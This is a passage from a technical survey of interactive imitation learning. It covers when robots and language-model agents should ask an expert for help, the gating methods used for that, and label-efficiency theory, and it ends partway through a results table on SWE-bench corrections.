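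ThriftyDAgger uses its risk estimate to detect familiar states that require precision. When a robot threads a ring over a cylinder, every demonstration passes through the same narrow approach, so the networks have plenty of data and may agree closely, but a small error can still wedge the ring against the side. The risk estimate is unreliable in states unlike its training data, so ThriftyDAgger relies on novelty there. Chernova and Veloso's distance test had a similar purpose to this novelty check.

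### Thresholds from a target rate

The user chooses only the share of steps at which the robot should request help. ThriftyDAgger then sets the novelty and risk thresholds for handover so that this share of previously visited states exceeds each one. With a target of 1% and 1,000 visited states, ten states exceed the novelty threshold and ten exceed the risk threshold. The robot takes back control only if the current state's risk is below the median for the states it has visited. Its action must also differ from the person's by less than the average difference in states where the person has acted. ThriftyDAgger updates these values after each episode.

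Because the thresholds depend on ranking, the risk estimate only has to place dangerous states above safe ones and doesn't have to be an accurate probability. But ranking also makes the number of requests depend on the target instead of the robot's skill. With a target of 1%, a robot that has nearly mastered its task will still tend to ask for help in its worst 1% of states, and one that fails constantly may ask too little. Requests from the novelty and risk tests also add together, so the total can exceed the target. In the main experiment, which used a 1% target, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, about 2% in total.

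Suppose the delivery robot has to pass through a narrow doorway. Using invented thresholds, it hands control to a person if novelty exceeds 0.20 or risk exceeds 0.60. It takes control back once risk is below 0.25 and the difference between the person's action and its own is below 0.05.

| Step | In control | Novelty | Difference | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | 0.04 | – | 0.20 | Continues |
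| 2 | Robot | 0.06 | – | 0.45 | Continues |
| 3 | Person | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | Robot requests help at the door frame |
| 4 | Person | – | 0.08 | 0.55 | Person continues |
| 5 | Person | – | 0.06 | 0.58 | Person continues |
| 6 | Person | – | 0.07 | 0.62 | Person continues |
| 7 | Person | – | 0.06 | 0.22 | Risk is low, but the actions still differ |
| 8 | Person | – | 0.03 | 0.15 | Robot takes control back |
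| 9 | Robot | 0.05 | – | 0.12 | Continues |
| 10 | Person | 0.31 | – | 0.30 | Robot requests help with an unfamiliar trolley |

If the robot had used a single risk threshold of 0.60 both for asking for help and for taking control back, it would have taken control back after step 4 and asked again at step 6, assuming the risk followed the same course. The person would then have taken over twice and performed four actions at the doorway, instead of taking over once and performing six. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden would have been 24 instead of 16. The longer takeover also gives the learner an unbroken example of how to get through the doorway.

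### Results on three tasks

The main test was the simulated ring task. Every method except behaviour cloning began with 30 demonstrations, or 2,687 human actions, and then trained for 10,000 steps with a person at a keyboard. Behaviour cloning received 45 demonstrations. The table shows totals over all of training, then success rates without and with human help.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
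|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | 4,004 | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 4,227 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 3,683 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 4,392 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 5,242 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 3,623 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 6,840 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy with few takeovers, but it required many human actions. After the initial demonstrations, the person supplied about 4,150 actions, compared with 1,700 under HG-DAgger and 1,000 under LazyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues did not compare the methods with equal numbers of labels, so some of the advantage may come from the additional data. More data doesn't fully explain the advantage, though, because the version without novelty did worse than HG-DAgger despite also using more human actions.

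On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger in 56. ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers (153 compared with 201) but more human actions (5,873 compared with 4,535). Without the novelty test, its success rate fell to 8%.

In the physical test, a surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight using only camera images. Training started from 25 demonstrations. Without human help, behaviour cloning succeeded in none of 15 trials, HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 after 31 takeovers, and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 after 27. With human help available, both interactive methods succeeded every time. The two-trial difference could easily be chance, but ThriftyDAgger did at least as well as HG-DAgger, in which a person chose when to step in.

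### Ten people and three robots

The strongest evidence for letting the robot ask for help comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task, in sessions of 350 steps. With the methods that request help, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and had no time for the game.

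| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger placed 80% more rings than the next best method, and its users found 58% more pairs than LazyDAgger's. Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger. They struggled to keep track of three robots at once under HG-DAgger, and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar states under SafeDAgger.

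The comparison depends partly on how often each robot was set to ask. SafeDAgger's threshold, taken from Zhang and Cho's work, marked about 20% of states as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger's target was 1%. A threshold that marked fewer states might have made SafeDAgger less annoying, but it would not have helped it recognise risky states.

### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that gates of this kind are only as reliable as the estimates behind their thresholds. The five networks have the same design and learn from overlapping data, so in a new state they may all make the same mistake. The novelty estimate is then low, and ThriftyDAgger relies on a risk estimate that is also unreliable in new states, so the robot can act incorrectly without asking for help.

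In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) measured how often this happens. They trained policies to succeed about half the time, ran each 100 times and recorded whether the robot asked for help. All the gates used diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each cell shows how often the robot asked for help in runs that failed, then in runs that succeeded.

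| Task | Ensemble variance | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% | 88% / 23% |
| Pushing, one expert | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% | 83% / 8% |
| Pushing, two experts | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% | 100% / 48% |
| Plugging in a charger | 22% / 73% | 26% / 69% | 68% / 18% |

In the first two tasks, the older gates triggered requests for help in most runs, whether or not the robot needed it. In the plugging task, they missed about three quarters of the failures and triggered requests more often when the robot was going to succeed than when it was going to fail. Lee and colleagues report accuracy figures for the older gates on this task that don't fit these rates, so the exact numbers are doubtful. They consider a missed failure more harmful than a false alarm, which only wastes a demonstration.

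One possible cause appears in the task with two experts, where one turned the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The networks therefore disagreed even in familiar states, so a threshold based on the variance in the training data was too high to detect unfamiliar ones.

### Using the diffusion policy's own training loss

Diff-DAgger needs only one policy. During training, a diffusion policy learns to recover expert actions from noisy copies. At run time, Diff-DAgger adds noise to the policy's own proposed action and measures how badly the policy recovers it. The robot asks for help if this loss exceeds a high percentile of the training losses (usually the 99th) for a set number of steps in a row (usually two). Clockwise and anticlockwise pushes both appear in the data, so either should have a low loss.

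After the same number of expert demonstrations, the policy trained with Diff-DAgger plugged in the charger in 84% of trials. The policies trained with ThriftyDAgger and the ensemble gate succeeded in 47% and 37%, both below the 49% for behaviour cloning. On the only task Lee and colleagues timed, updating a single policy was 7.8 times faster than updating an ensemble.

### Thresholds that adapt to the expert's answers

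A threshold based on old data can also miss a change in what the expert wants. ConformalDAgger, from Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adjusts its uncertainty during the run. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods for building ranges that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. The robot keeps a range around its proposed action and asks for help when the range becomes too wide. After each expert answer, it updates the half-width q:

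q ← q + (γ/p)(miss − α).

Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's action lay outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the accepted share of misses, p is the probability of receiving an answer at that step, and γ is a step size. When α is 0.1, a miss widens the range nine times as much as a correct prediction narrows it. Dividing by p gives more weight to answers from steps where an answer was unlikely.

In a simulated task, the expert switched to a new goal about a third of the way through training. The expert's share of the actions rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The expert's extra actions helped the robot learn the new goal faster. When the expert's goal stayed the same, or only the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger did about as well as EnsembleDAgger.

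The range has the same width in every state and changes only after an answer, so it cannot flag a dangerous state in advance. In the version for a real robot, the robot asks only when the range is wider than a fixed threshold, so if it started with a narrow range and received no unprompted feedback, it would never ask. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by giving expert feedback at random in about 20% of steps. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to adapt requests to the robot's progress and the outcomes of past interventions.

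### Failure detectors for large robot policies

Vision-language-action models are expensive to train, which makes an ensemble of them impractical. Recent work therefore adds a separate failure detector to a single policy. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the model's internal features and the outcomes of past runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) learns from successful runs alone and treats departures from them as warnings. Like ThriftyDAgger, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals, and it raises an alarm if either passes its threshold.

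These detectors commonly use conformal thresholds. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, uses successful runs held back from training to set a threshold that varies over the course of a run. If 5% of these runs exceed the threshold, a new successful run should cause a false alarm about 5% of the time, provided it resembles the old ones. This limits unnecessary requests, but it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. Retraining the policy can also make new runs differ from the old ones, in which case the false-alarm rate may no longer hold.

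Detectors may not carry over to new tasks either. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether a detector can identify the type of failure. On a real robot, the best detector was right 57% of the time on tasks it had seen and 16% of the time on new ones, where random guessing would score 20%.

The gate in *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it doesn't need retraining. A general-purpose model uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot requests help if estimated progress drops sharply, as when it loses its grip on an object, or stops rising for a longer period. The paper scores gates on four simulated tasks by averaging the share of failures detected and the share of successes left uninterrupted.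 With its best settings, the Reward-DAgger gate scored at least 96% on every task, higher than ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger or SAFE.

Li and colleagues then used one fixed setting on four real tasks, such as stacking blocks and taking bread from a toaster. The starting policy succeeded in 39 of 80 trials. After two rounds of corrections, it succeeded in 51 with Reward-DAgger, 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger. Eighty trials are too few to distinguish the methods reliably, but the older gates also interrupted many runs that were going well. They left SAFE out of this test because thresholds set from only 20 runs were too unstable.

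Reward-DAgger reacts only after something has gone wrong. A robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the gate detects that progress has stopped, and by then an object may already have fallen. Li and colleagues therefore consider it poorly suited to high-risk tasks and suggest adding a model that predicts failures before the robot acts.

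## Does asking interactively need fewer labels than copying recorded demonstrations?

ThriftyDAgger requests fewer labels than DAgger, but the expert could spend the time used to answer those requests recording more demonstrations. In a task of H steps, DAgger's error bound grows with μH, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The older bound for cloning grows with H², but Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can often avoid this quadratic growth. Whether interaction still saves labels depends first on how one counts them.

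### A bound that counts whole runs

Foster and colleagues train the cloned policy with the logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Adding up this loss over a run gives −log of the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so the policy with the lowest total is the one that makes the recorded runs most probable. If the expert never acts at random, its regret is at most of order

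R log|Π| / n,

where R is the most reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs.

The argument is simplest if every candidate is deterministic. A candidate is bad if it would disagree with the expert at least once in more than a share p of the expert's runs. The chance that a bad candidate matches the expert in all n recorded runs is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−pn). The chance that at least one bad candidate does so is then at most |Π| exp(−pn), which becomes small once p is a little above log|Π|/n. If none does, any candidate that fits the recordings matches the expert from start to finish in all but a share p of runs, so it loses at most R × p.

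Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so H and R are both 1,000. Suppose also that there are about 485 million candidates, so log|Π| is 20. With 100 recorded runs, p is about 20% and the bound is 200. For candidates that act partly at random, the proof replaces p with the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two policies' distributions over whole runs differ. If the expert also acts at random, the bound generally shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n.

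The older bound of H²ε still holds, but ε is the error rate per state, and each run supplies 1,000 labelled states. One disagreement in every five runs makes ε equal to 0.02%, so H²ε is again 200. The bound grows linearly with run length here, rather than quadratically, because ε falls as runs get longer.

The two most important assumptions are that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner instead fits a separate policy for each step, each chosen from 485 million candidates, log|Π| rises from 20 to 20,000 and the bound grows with H² again.

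Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction cannot improve on this rate in general if we count the number of runs needed. For example, one run in 1,000 might take place in an unusual building where the delivery robot needs different actions throughout. With 100 runs, neither a cloning learner nor an interactive one is likely to see that building, and the robot can lose up to R whenever it ends up there, even if the learner has asked the expert about every state in the other buildings.

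They note that interaction may still help if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, if the expert reports the values of actions, as in AggreVaTe, or if the learner can deliberately travel to informative states. For example, a robot that could choose to visit the unusual building would not have to wait to come across it by chance.

### A separate action for every step

Interaction can also reduce the number of runs needed when the learner must learn each step separately. The standard case is a table that lists an action for each of S states at each of H steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, for such a table, copying the expert wherever possible loses at most on the order of SH² log(N)/N in reward after N recorded runs. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves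 that no method limited to recordings can avoid the factor of H², even if the expert recovers easily from mistakes. An interactive learner can reduce the loss to the order of μSH/N, where μ is the most reward that one mistake can lose if the expert acts from then on.

A low μ makes this difference possible because one wrong action then adds little to the loss if the expert takes over afterward. An interactive learner that reaches a state the expert never enters can ask how to recover, which recordings cannot show. If even the expert could not recover, asking would not help, and the worst-case loss grows with H² for both kinds of learner.

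A learner that knows where every action leads falls in between. It can use the recorded actions to simulate more expert runs, as long as those runs stay in states the recordings cover. The table compares the three rates for 100 states, 100 steps, a μ of 1 and 100,000 runs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner has | Rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | SH²/N | 10 |
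| Recordings and known dynamics | SH^1.5/N | 1 |
| Interaction with the expert | μSH/N | 0.1 |

These results are compatible with Foster and colleagues' limit on interaction, which rules out savings for only some problems. The results apply less directly to robots, whose neural networks usually share parameters across steps. Rajaraman and colleagues show how much sharing matters when experts follow a linear rule with d weights. Cloning loses on the order of dH²/N if each step has its own weights, but a suitable method loses only on the order of dH/N if all steps share them.

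### Paying for each labelled state

A run of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 expert actions, and an interactive learner may not need all of them. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count labelled states. Their algorithm STAGGER (State-wise DAgger) asks for one label per run:

1. Run the current policy and pick one of the visited states at random.
2. Ask the expert for the right action there.
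3. Update the policy and start a new run.

DAgger would label the whole run before changing the policy, so all 1,000 labels would come from the same outdated policy. Li and Zhang show that this delay can multiply the number of labels needed by H.

In the analysed version, the learner starts with equal weights on B candidate policies. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the expert's action, much as Bayes' rule updates beliefs about rewards. At each step, the learner picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.

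The expert's own policy is on the list and predicts every answer with certainty, so the learner's total logarithmic loss can never exceed log B. Its expected number of disagreements with the expert, added up over all the labels, is no larger than that total. With N labels, the average disagreement rate is therefore at most about log B / N. Multiplying by μH, as in DAgger's guarantee, gives a loss of at most

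μH log B / N.

A small extra term accounts for the chance of unlucky samples. Li and Zhang define μ as a difference in Q-values but print it with the opposite sign. That would make μ zero for any optimal expert, but their bound requires μ to measure how much worse a wrong action is than the expert's.

In the earlier example, H = R = 1,000 and log B = 20. With 100,000 labels, the disagreement rate is at most about 0.02%, so if μ is 10, the bound is 10 × 1,000 × 0.0002 = 2. The same number of recorded actions makes up 100 expert runs, for which the cloning bound is 200.

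But interactive labels usually cost more than recorded ones. If one interactive label costs as much as C recorded actions, the budget for 100,000 interactive labels buys 100 × C recorded runs of 1,000 actions each.

| Price ratio C | Recorded runs | Cloning bound | STAGGER bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 2 |

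Interaction breaks even when an interactive label takes R/μ times as much effort as a recorded one, or 100 times here. If a single mistake can lose the entire reward, μ equals R and interaction has no advantage at any effort ratio above 1. Chernova and Veloso's expert recorded 300 driving actions in about a minute, or one every 0.2 seconds. If a person needs five seconds to understand an isolated state and answer, the effort ratio C is 25. Takeovers may require less effort per label because the person answers for a continuous stretch, but Li and Zhang leave that case for future work.

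They also don't account for the burden of running the learner's policy. STAGGER saves expert time but uses more robot time, since it needs 100,000 runs to collect 100,000 labels, whereas cloning needs 100 expert runs. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but a physical robot would wear out or need someone to reset it after each run. If cloning also had 100,000 recorded runs, it would have the better bound, 0.2 against 2.

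Both figures are upper bounds, so the hundredfold difference at equal prices doesn't prove that cloning performs that much worse. Li and Zhang tested the two methods on four simulated walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with neural networks as experts and 1,000 steps per run. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The advantage was clearer on the harder tasks than on Ant and Hopper. On Walker, Li and Zhang suggest that interaction would still be worthwhile if each interactive label cost three times as much as a recorded one.

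A saving of two or three times is far smaller than the worked example might suggest. One likely reason is that performance on these tasks depends little on the horizon, so cloning does better than its worst-case bound. The theory also covers only discrete actions, whereas the robots had continuous controls. With a saving this small, recording more demonstrations would probably have been better at a price ratio of 25.

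### Starting with recordings and asking later

A learner can combine recorded demonstrations with interactive labels. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, first discards every candidate policy that contradicts the recordings, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the bounds for using each source alone, although its bound for recordings can be weaker than that of ordinary cloning by up to a factor of H.

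The combination can also beat both methods, as in an invented driving problem. A car drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action sends it over. Occasionally the car is moved at random to one of many safe slopes, from which the expert returns to the edge. A wrong action on a slope takes the car to a rest area, where it stays until it finds the right way out. The expert knows the way out but never enters the rest area.

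Cloning cannot learn to leave the rest area, so it needs recordings from nearly all the slopes to avoid ending up there. STAGGER could ask about the rest area, but its early policies keep driving off the cliff. WARM-STAGGER learns the cliff road from recordings and needs only a few interactive labels to learn how to leave the rest area. Its total cost is of order S + C, where S is the number of states. Cloning and STAGGER can still lose an amount proportional to H after each uses on the order of H × S labels.

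In a simulation with 200 cliff states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per run, cloning did poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slopes. Starting with 800 recorded actions gave WARM-STAGGER a large advantage at the same total cost. When it started with only 200, it first had to learn more of the cliff road through interaction.

On the MuJoCo tasks, Li and Zhang gave each method a budget of 400 or 1,200 labels and had WARM-STAGGER use an eighth, a quarter or half of it for recordings. When recorded and interactive labels counted equally against the budget, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER, except on Ant, where it did better. When an interactive label counted twice as much as a recorded one, WARM-STAGGER did best on all four tasks with a suitable share of recordings. A user would have to guess that share in advance.

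### Asking only when the answer could change the action

STAGGER picks one state per run at random, so it often asks about actions it already knows. In selective sampling, the learner considers each state as it arrives and asks only if it could be wrong about the best action. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) develops such a rule for experts who sometimes make mistakes.

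With two actions, the learner estimates a score f between −1 and 1 for each state, where (1 + f)/2 is the probability that the expert picks the first action. It also computes Δ, the largest difference between its estimate and that of any other model that still fits the earlier answers. It then asks if

|f| ≤ Δ.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates that the operator goes around the mud 78% of the time, which makes f equal to 0.56. If Δ is 0.7, the true score could be as low as −0.14. The operator might then prefer driving straight, so the robot asks. If Δ is 0.3, the score is at least 0.26, and going around is the better action under every remaining model. The robot then doesn't ask, even though it can't predict the operator's next answer with certainty. Action entropy would be the same in both cases.

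The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the expert's most likely action and the next most likely one. If the margin is at least ε in every state, the number of questions is at most of order

E × log|F| / ε²,

where F is the set of candidate models. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which the earlier answers leave the next one open. With log|F| = 20, ε = 0.5 and E = 10, this gives 800 questions, whether the learner makes 10,000 decisions or a million. States where the expert is almost indifferent add to the total, because the learner may keep asking about them.

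For linear models, the eluder dimension is about the number of weights. In other cases, it can be almost as large as the number of candidates. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. A similar difficulty arises with Nowak's separate intervals, where each answer eliminates only one possibility.

Their imitation algorithm, RAVIOLI, applies the rule at every step of a run. It requires the expert to have a clear margin only in the states that the best version of the expert's policy would visit. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who usually know what to do while driving themselves but may be unsure in an unfamiliar emergency. Applying selective sampling directly to DAgger would require a clear margin in any state the learner might reach. Laskey and colleagues' experiment with students suggests that this is too much to expect of people.

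The weaker requirement makes the bound larger. If each of 100 steps has its own model and the other numbers stay the same, the bound rises to about eight million questions. DAgger asks 100 questions per run, so the guaranteed saving begins only after 80,000 runs. In practice, the saving may come much sooner. On cart-pole, RAVIOLI asked significantly fewer questions than learners that asked at every step, and performed as well.

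### When the expert sometimes slips

Foster and colleagues' bound compares the learner with the expert who made the recordings. If that expert makes occasional mistakes, we may instead want the learner to match what the expert would do without those mistakes. Sekhari and colleagues prove that learning this policy from recordings alone can take on the order of 2ᴴ runs for a task with H steps, or about a billion runs for 30 steps, even if the expert is always clearly most likely to choose the right action.

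Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, show how the difficulty depends on the error rate. In their model, the expert follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability η at each step. For recordings, the number of runs needed grows with

(1 − η)^−(H + 2).

At an error rate of 5%, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. Only 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no errors. After an error, the recording may continue in states that the good policy would never visit, so the learner sees few examples of the right actions late in a run.

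An interactive learner can run its own policy without adding these slips, reach the later states and ask the expert there. The expert's answer may still be wrong, but a wrong answer no longer changes where the run goes. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the horizon H if the expert's intended policy is deterministic and the errors are not too frequent or too concentrated on one action. If the intended policy is itself random, their algorithm NAIL needs a number of runs that grows at most with H², provided the learner knows the pattern of errors.

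They tested a practical version on language models, where cloning means training on a stronger model's written answers. The usual interactive alternative is on-policy distillation. The learner writes an answer, and the stronger model gives its probabilities for each next token. Standard distillation draws the learner's tokens at random, while NAIL always takes the most likely one.

On a task of adding 31 numbers modulo 7, the expert had a 20% chance of error on each token. NAIL reached perfect accuracy, but cloning and standard distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. The test was especially hard for standard distillation, because the simulated expert gave only random labels after the first error in an answer, and a learner that picks tokens at random makes such errors more often. Interaction alone was therefore not enough, and the learner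 also had to avoid adding its own noise.

When the teacher sampled its tokens so randomly that it solved no grade-school mathematics problems, one of the two versions of NAIL still learned to solve some, while every other method solved none. With less random sampling, every interactive method beat cloning, so noise that severe cannot explain their advantage there. Another possible reason is that the learner, with about a quarter as many parameters as the teacher, was unable to copy it.

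### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They improved a language model through reinforcement learning, then used it as the expert for a copy of the original model, so the learner could represent the expert's policy. On number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, cloning matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

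When the demonstrations came from sources the learner could not represent, cloning fell well short. On grade-school problems, for example, the expert was a much larger model with accuracy above 95%. These findings support Foster and colleagues' bound and one of their exceptions. They conflict with earlier reports, cited by Sriraman and colleagues, that distillation beats cloning even when teacher and learner have the same design. A noisy teacher might explain the difference.

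Zhang and colleagues also prove that this problem doesn't depend on the horizon. Suppose a strong expert usually solves problems by a shortcut that the learner cannot carry out, and only one answer in 1,000 uses a longer method that the learner could copy. Most recorded solutions are then useless to the learner. With log|Π| = 20, the worst case requires on the order of 200,000 demonstrations to reduce the failure rate to 10%, even though each answer counts as a single action. An interactive learner can try the longer method itself and ask the expert to score it.

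The score helps only if the expert rates correct answers highly even when they differ from its own. In a toy example, an answer is a point on a plane and is correct if its vertical coordinate is positive. The expert's answers are centred two units above and two units to the left of the origin. A learner that cannot move left can still move up, and is correct 97.7% of the time. A learner restricted to a diagonal, where moving up also means moving right, can only get closer to the expert vertically by getting further away horizontally, and is correct only 50% of the time.

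The choice of expert can therefore matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues distilled each of two equal-sized models into the same small learner, which initially solved 25.0% of a set of competition problems. One expert raised its score to 32.8% and the other to 27.1%. Their analysis also assumes that the expert can compute the probability of the learner's whole answer, which a language model can do but a person cannot.

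A learner may also be able to represent how good the expert's actions are but not how the expert chooses among them. For example, an operator may choose between two equally short routes by a complicated habit. Copying the habit could take a large network, but the routes' Q-values are simply equal. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that an interactive learner can succeed if its candidate value functions include the expert's. With recordings alone, the number of runs must in general grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

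OVI learns the policy one time step at a time. At each step, it runs the policy learned for the earlier steps and queries the expert for actions in the states it reaches. It then finds the candidate value function under which the learner's actions fall furthest short of the expert's, and adjusts the policy to reduce that gap. The expert's true value function is one of the candidates, so if the gap is small under all of them, it is small under the true one. OVI never observes a reward, so it needs less from the expert than AggreVaTe does.

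Viano and colleagues compared OVI with cloning, DAgger and a method that learns values from recordings, using ten expert runs or ten rounds of questions. OVI did best when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's, which supports the idea that interaction and value estimates work better together than separately. The number of questions proven to be enough is much less encouraging, because it grows with H⁵/ε⁴, where H is the number of steps and ε is the acceptable loss. It comes to about 28 billion for ten steps, four actions, 485 million candidate value functions, a total reward of at most 1 and an ε of 0.1.

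## Correcting language-model agents on their own software-engineering runs

A person who answers an interactive query needs time to understand the state, which can cancel out the time saved by asking fewer questions. If the learner is a language model, a stronger language model can be the expert instead. Researchers often try this on software repair, because a project's own tests can show whether a run succeeded.

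The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code. At each turn, it writes reasoning and a command, such as one that opens a file. A program called a scaffold runs the command and returns the output. The run ends when the agent submits a patch (a proposed change to the code) or runs out of turns. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for such agents, has 500 tasks based on real GitHub issues. An agent solves a task if its patch passes the tests.

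The state is the whole history of the run, so a mistake can cause covariate shift even if it doesn't change the code. If an agent opens ten irrelevant files, for example, their contents fill the text it reads before every later turn. An expert that goes straight to the right file never produces such a history.

### Letting the expert finish the run

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, let the learner start each run and the expert finish it:

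1. Choose a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. Let the learner work on the task until that turn.
3. Convert the history to the expert's format, and let the expert continue without telling it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Keep the run only if the final patch passes all the tests.
5. Train the learner to predict the expert's turns, using its own earlier turns only as context.

In one example, the task was to fix yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. The program should have accepted a list of files to ignore, but it only accepted a single string. The learner searched for the word "ignore", found the right file, and then read the same three files in small pieces for the rest of its 29 turns. The expert took over, read the last two pieces and identified two places in the code that rejected lists. It wrote a script to reproduce the error, changed the code and kept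 testing until everything passed. The learner's training data now included an example of how to stop reading and fix the problem after getting stuck in this way.

The switch is random so that the data cover many of the states the learner reaches. Letting the expert finish produces a patch that can be tested, whereas DAgger would record one expert action per state without showing whether it led to a working patch. Training also takes less computation, because the expert's turns form one continuous text that the model can process in a single pass.

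Keeping only successful runs means the learner gets no training on its worst mistakes, including how to avoid them, a drawback that Lauffer and colleagues don't discuss. If the learner makes a mistake that even the expert cannot repair, the run fails and is left out of the data.

The method also loses DAgger's guarantee, because the expert's actions determine the states after the switch. If the expert takes over after turn 10 of a 40-turn run, it has written about three quarters of the history by the last turn. The learner's part of each run also comes from the learner as it was before training. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new corrections in several rounds as the learner changes.

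### Leaving out the learner's turns and repetitive runs

Step 5 mattered a great deal for the larger of the two learners, which had 32 billion parameters. It solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training on corrections and 40.0% afterwards, but only 31.8% when the researchers also trained it on its own turns. For the smaller learner, which had 7 billion parameters, including its own turns made no difference.

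A run that passes the tests can still be a poor training example, because some tasks are easy enough that an agent can get stuck in a loop and still solve them. Such a run contains many nearly identical actions, which have a large combined effect on training. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any run in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row.

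This filter removed 3.6% of the runs for the 32B learner and 8.5% for the 7B learner. Without it, the 32B learner's score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of tasks from the same source, the 7B learner's score fell from 17% to 11%, below its 13.3% before this training. The yamllint run is puzzling because it comes from the training data, yet the learner reads files more than 20 times in a row. Perhaps the filter checked only the expert's turns, or the researchers took the example from the data before filtering.

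### Measuring how far the histories drift apart

Lauffer and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly. They used two learners that other researchers had trained by cloning the same expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted ten tasks 50 times. At every turn, a separate model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar histories represented by nearby points.

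They then compared the learner's points with the expert's using the Fréchet distance, which grows when two groups of points have different centres or different spreads. With a single number per history, it would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where m is a group's mean and σ its standard deviation. Means of 0 and 3 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give a distance of 9 + 1 = 10.

The distance between learner and expert fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between random subsets of the expert's runs stayed very low, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the rise. This is consistent with small differences accumulating, even in a learner trained to copy the expert.

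The size of the distance is harder to interpret. Each calculation used only ten histories to describe a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions. Two histories can also differ in wording without one being worse. The measurements at late turns may depend heavily on difficult tasks, because runs on easy ones have already ended. Lauffer and colleagues measured only cloned learners, so the result shows the problem but not whether corrections reduce it.

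### What the corrections added

The 32B learner first trained on 2,000 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows its scores on SWE-bench Verified after further training on different data.

| Additional training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
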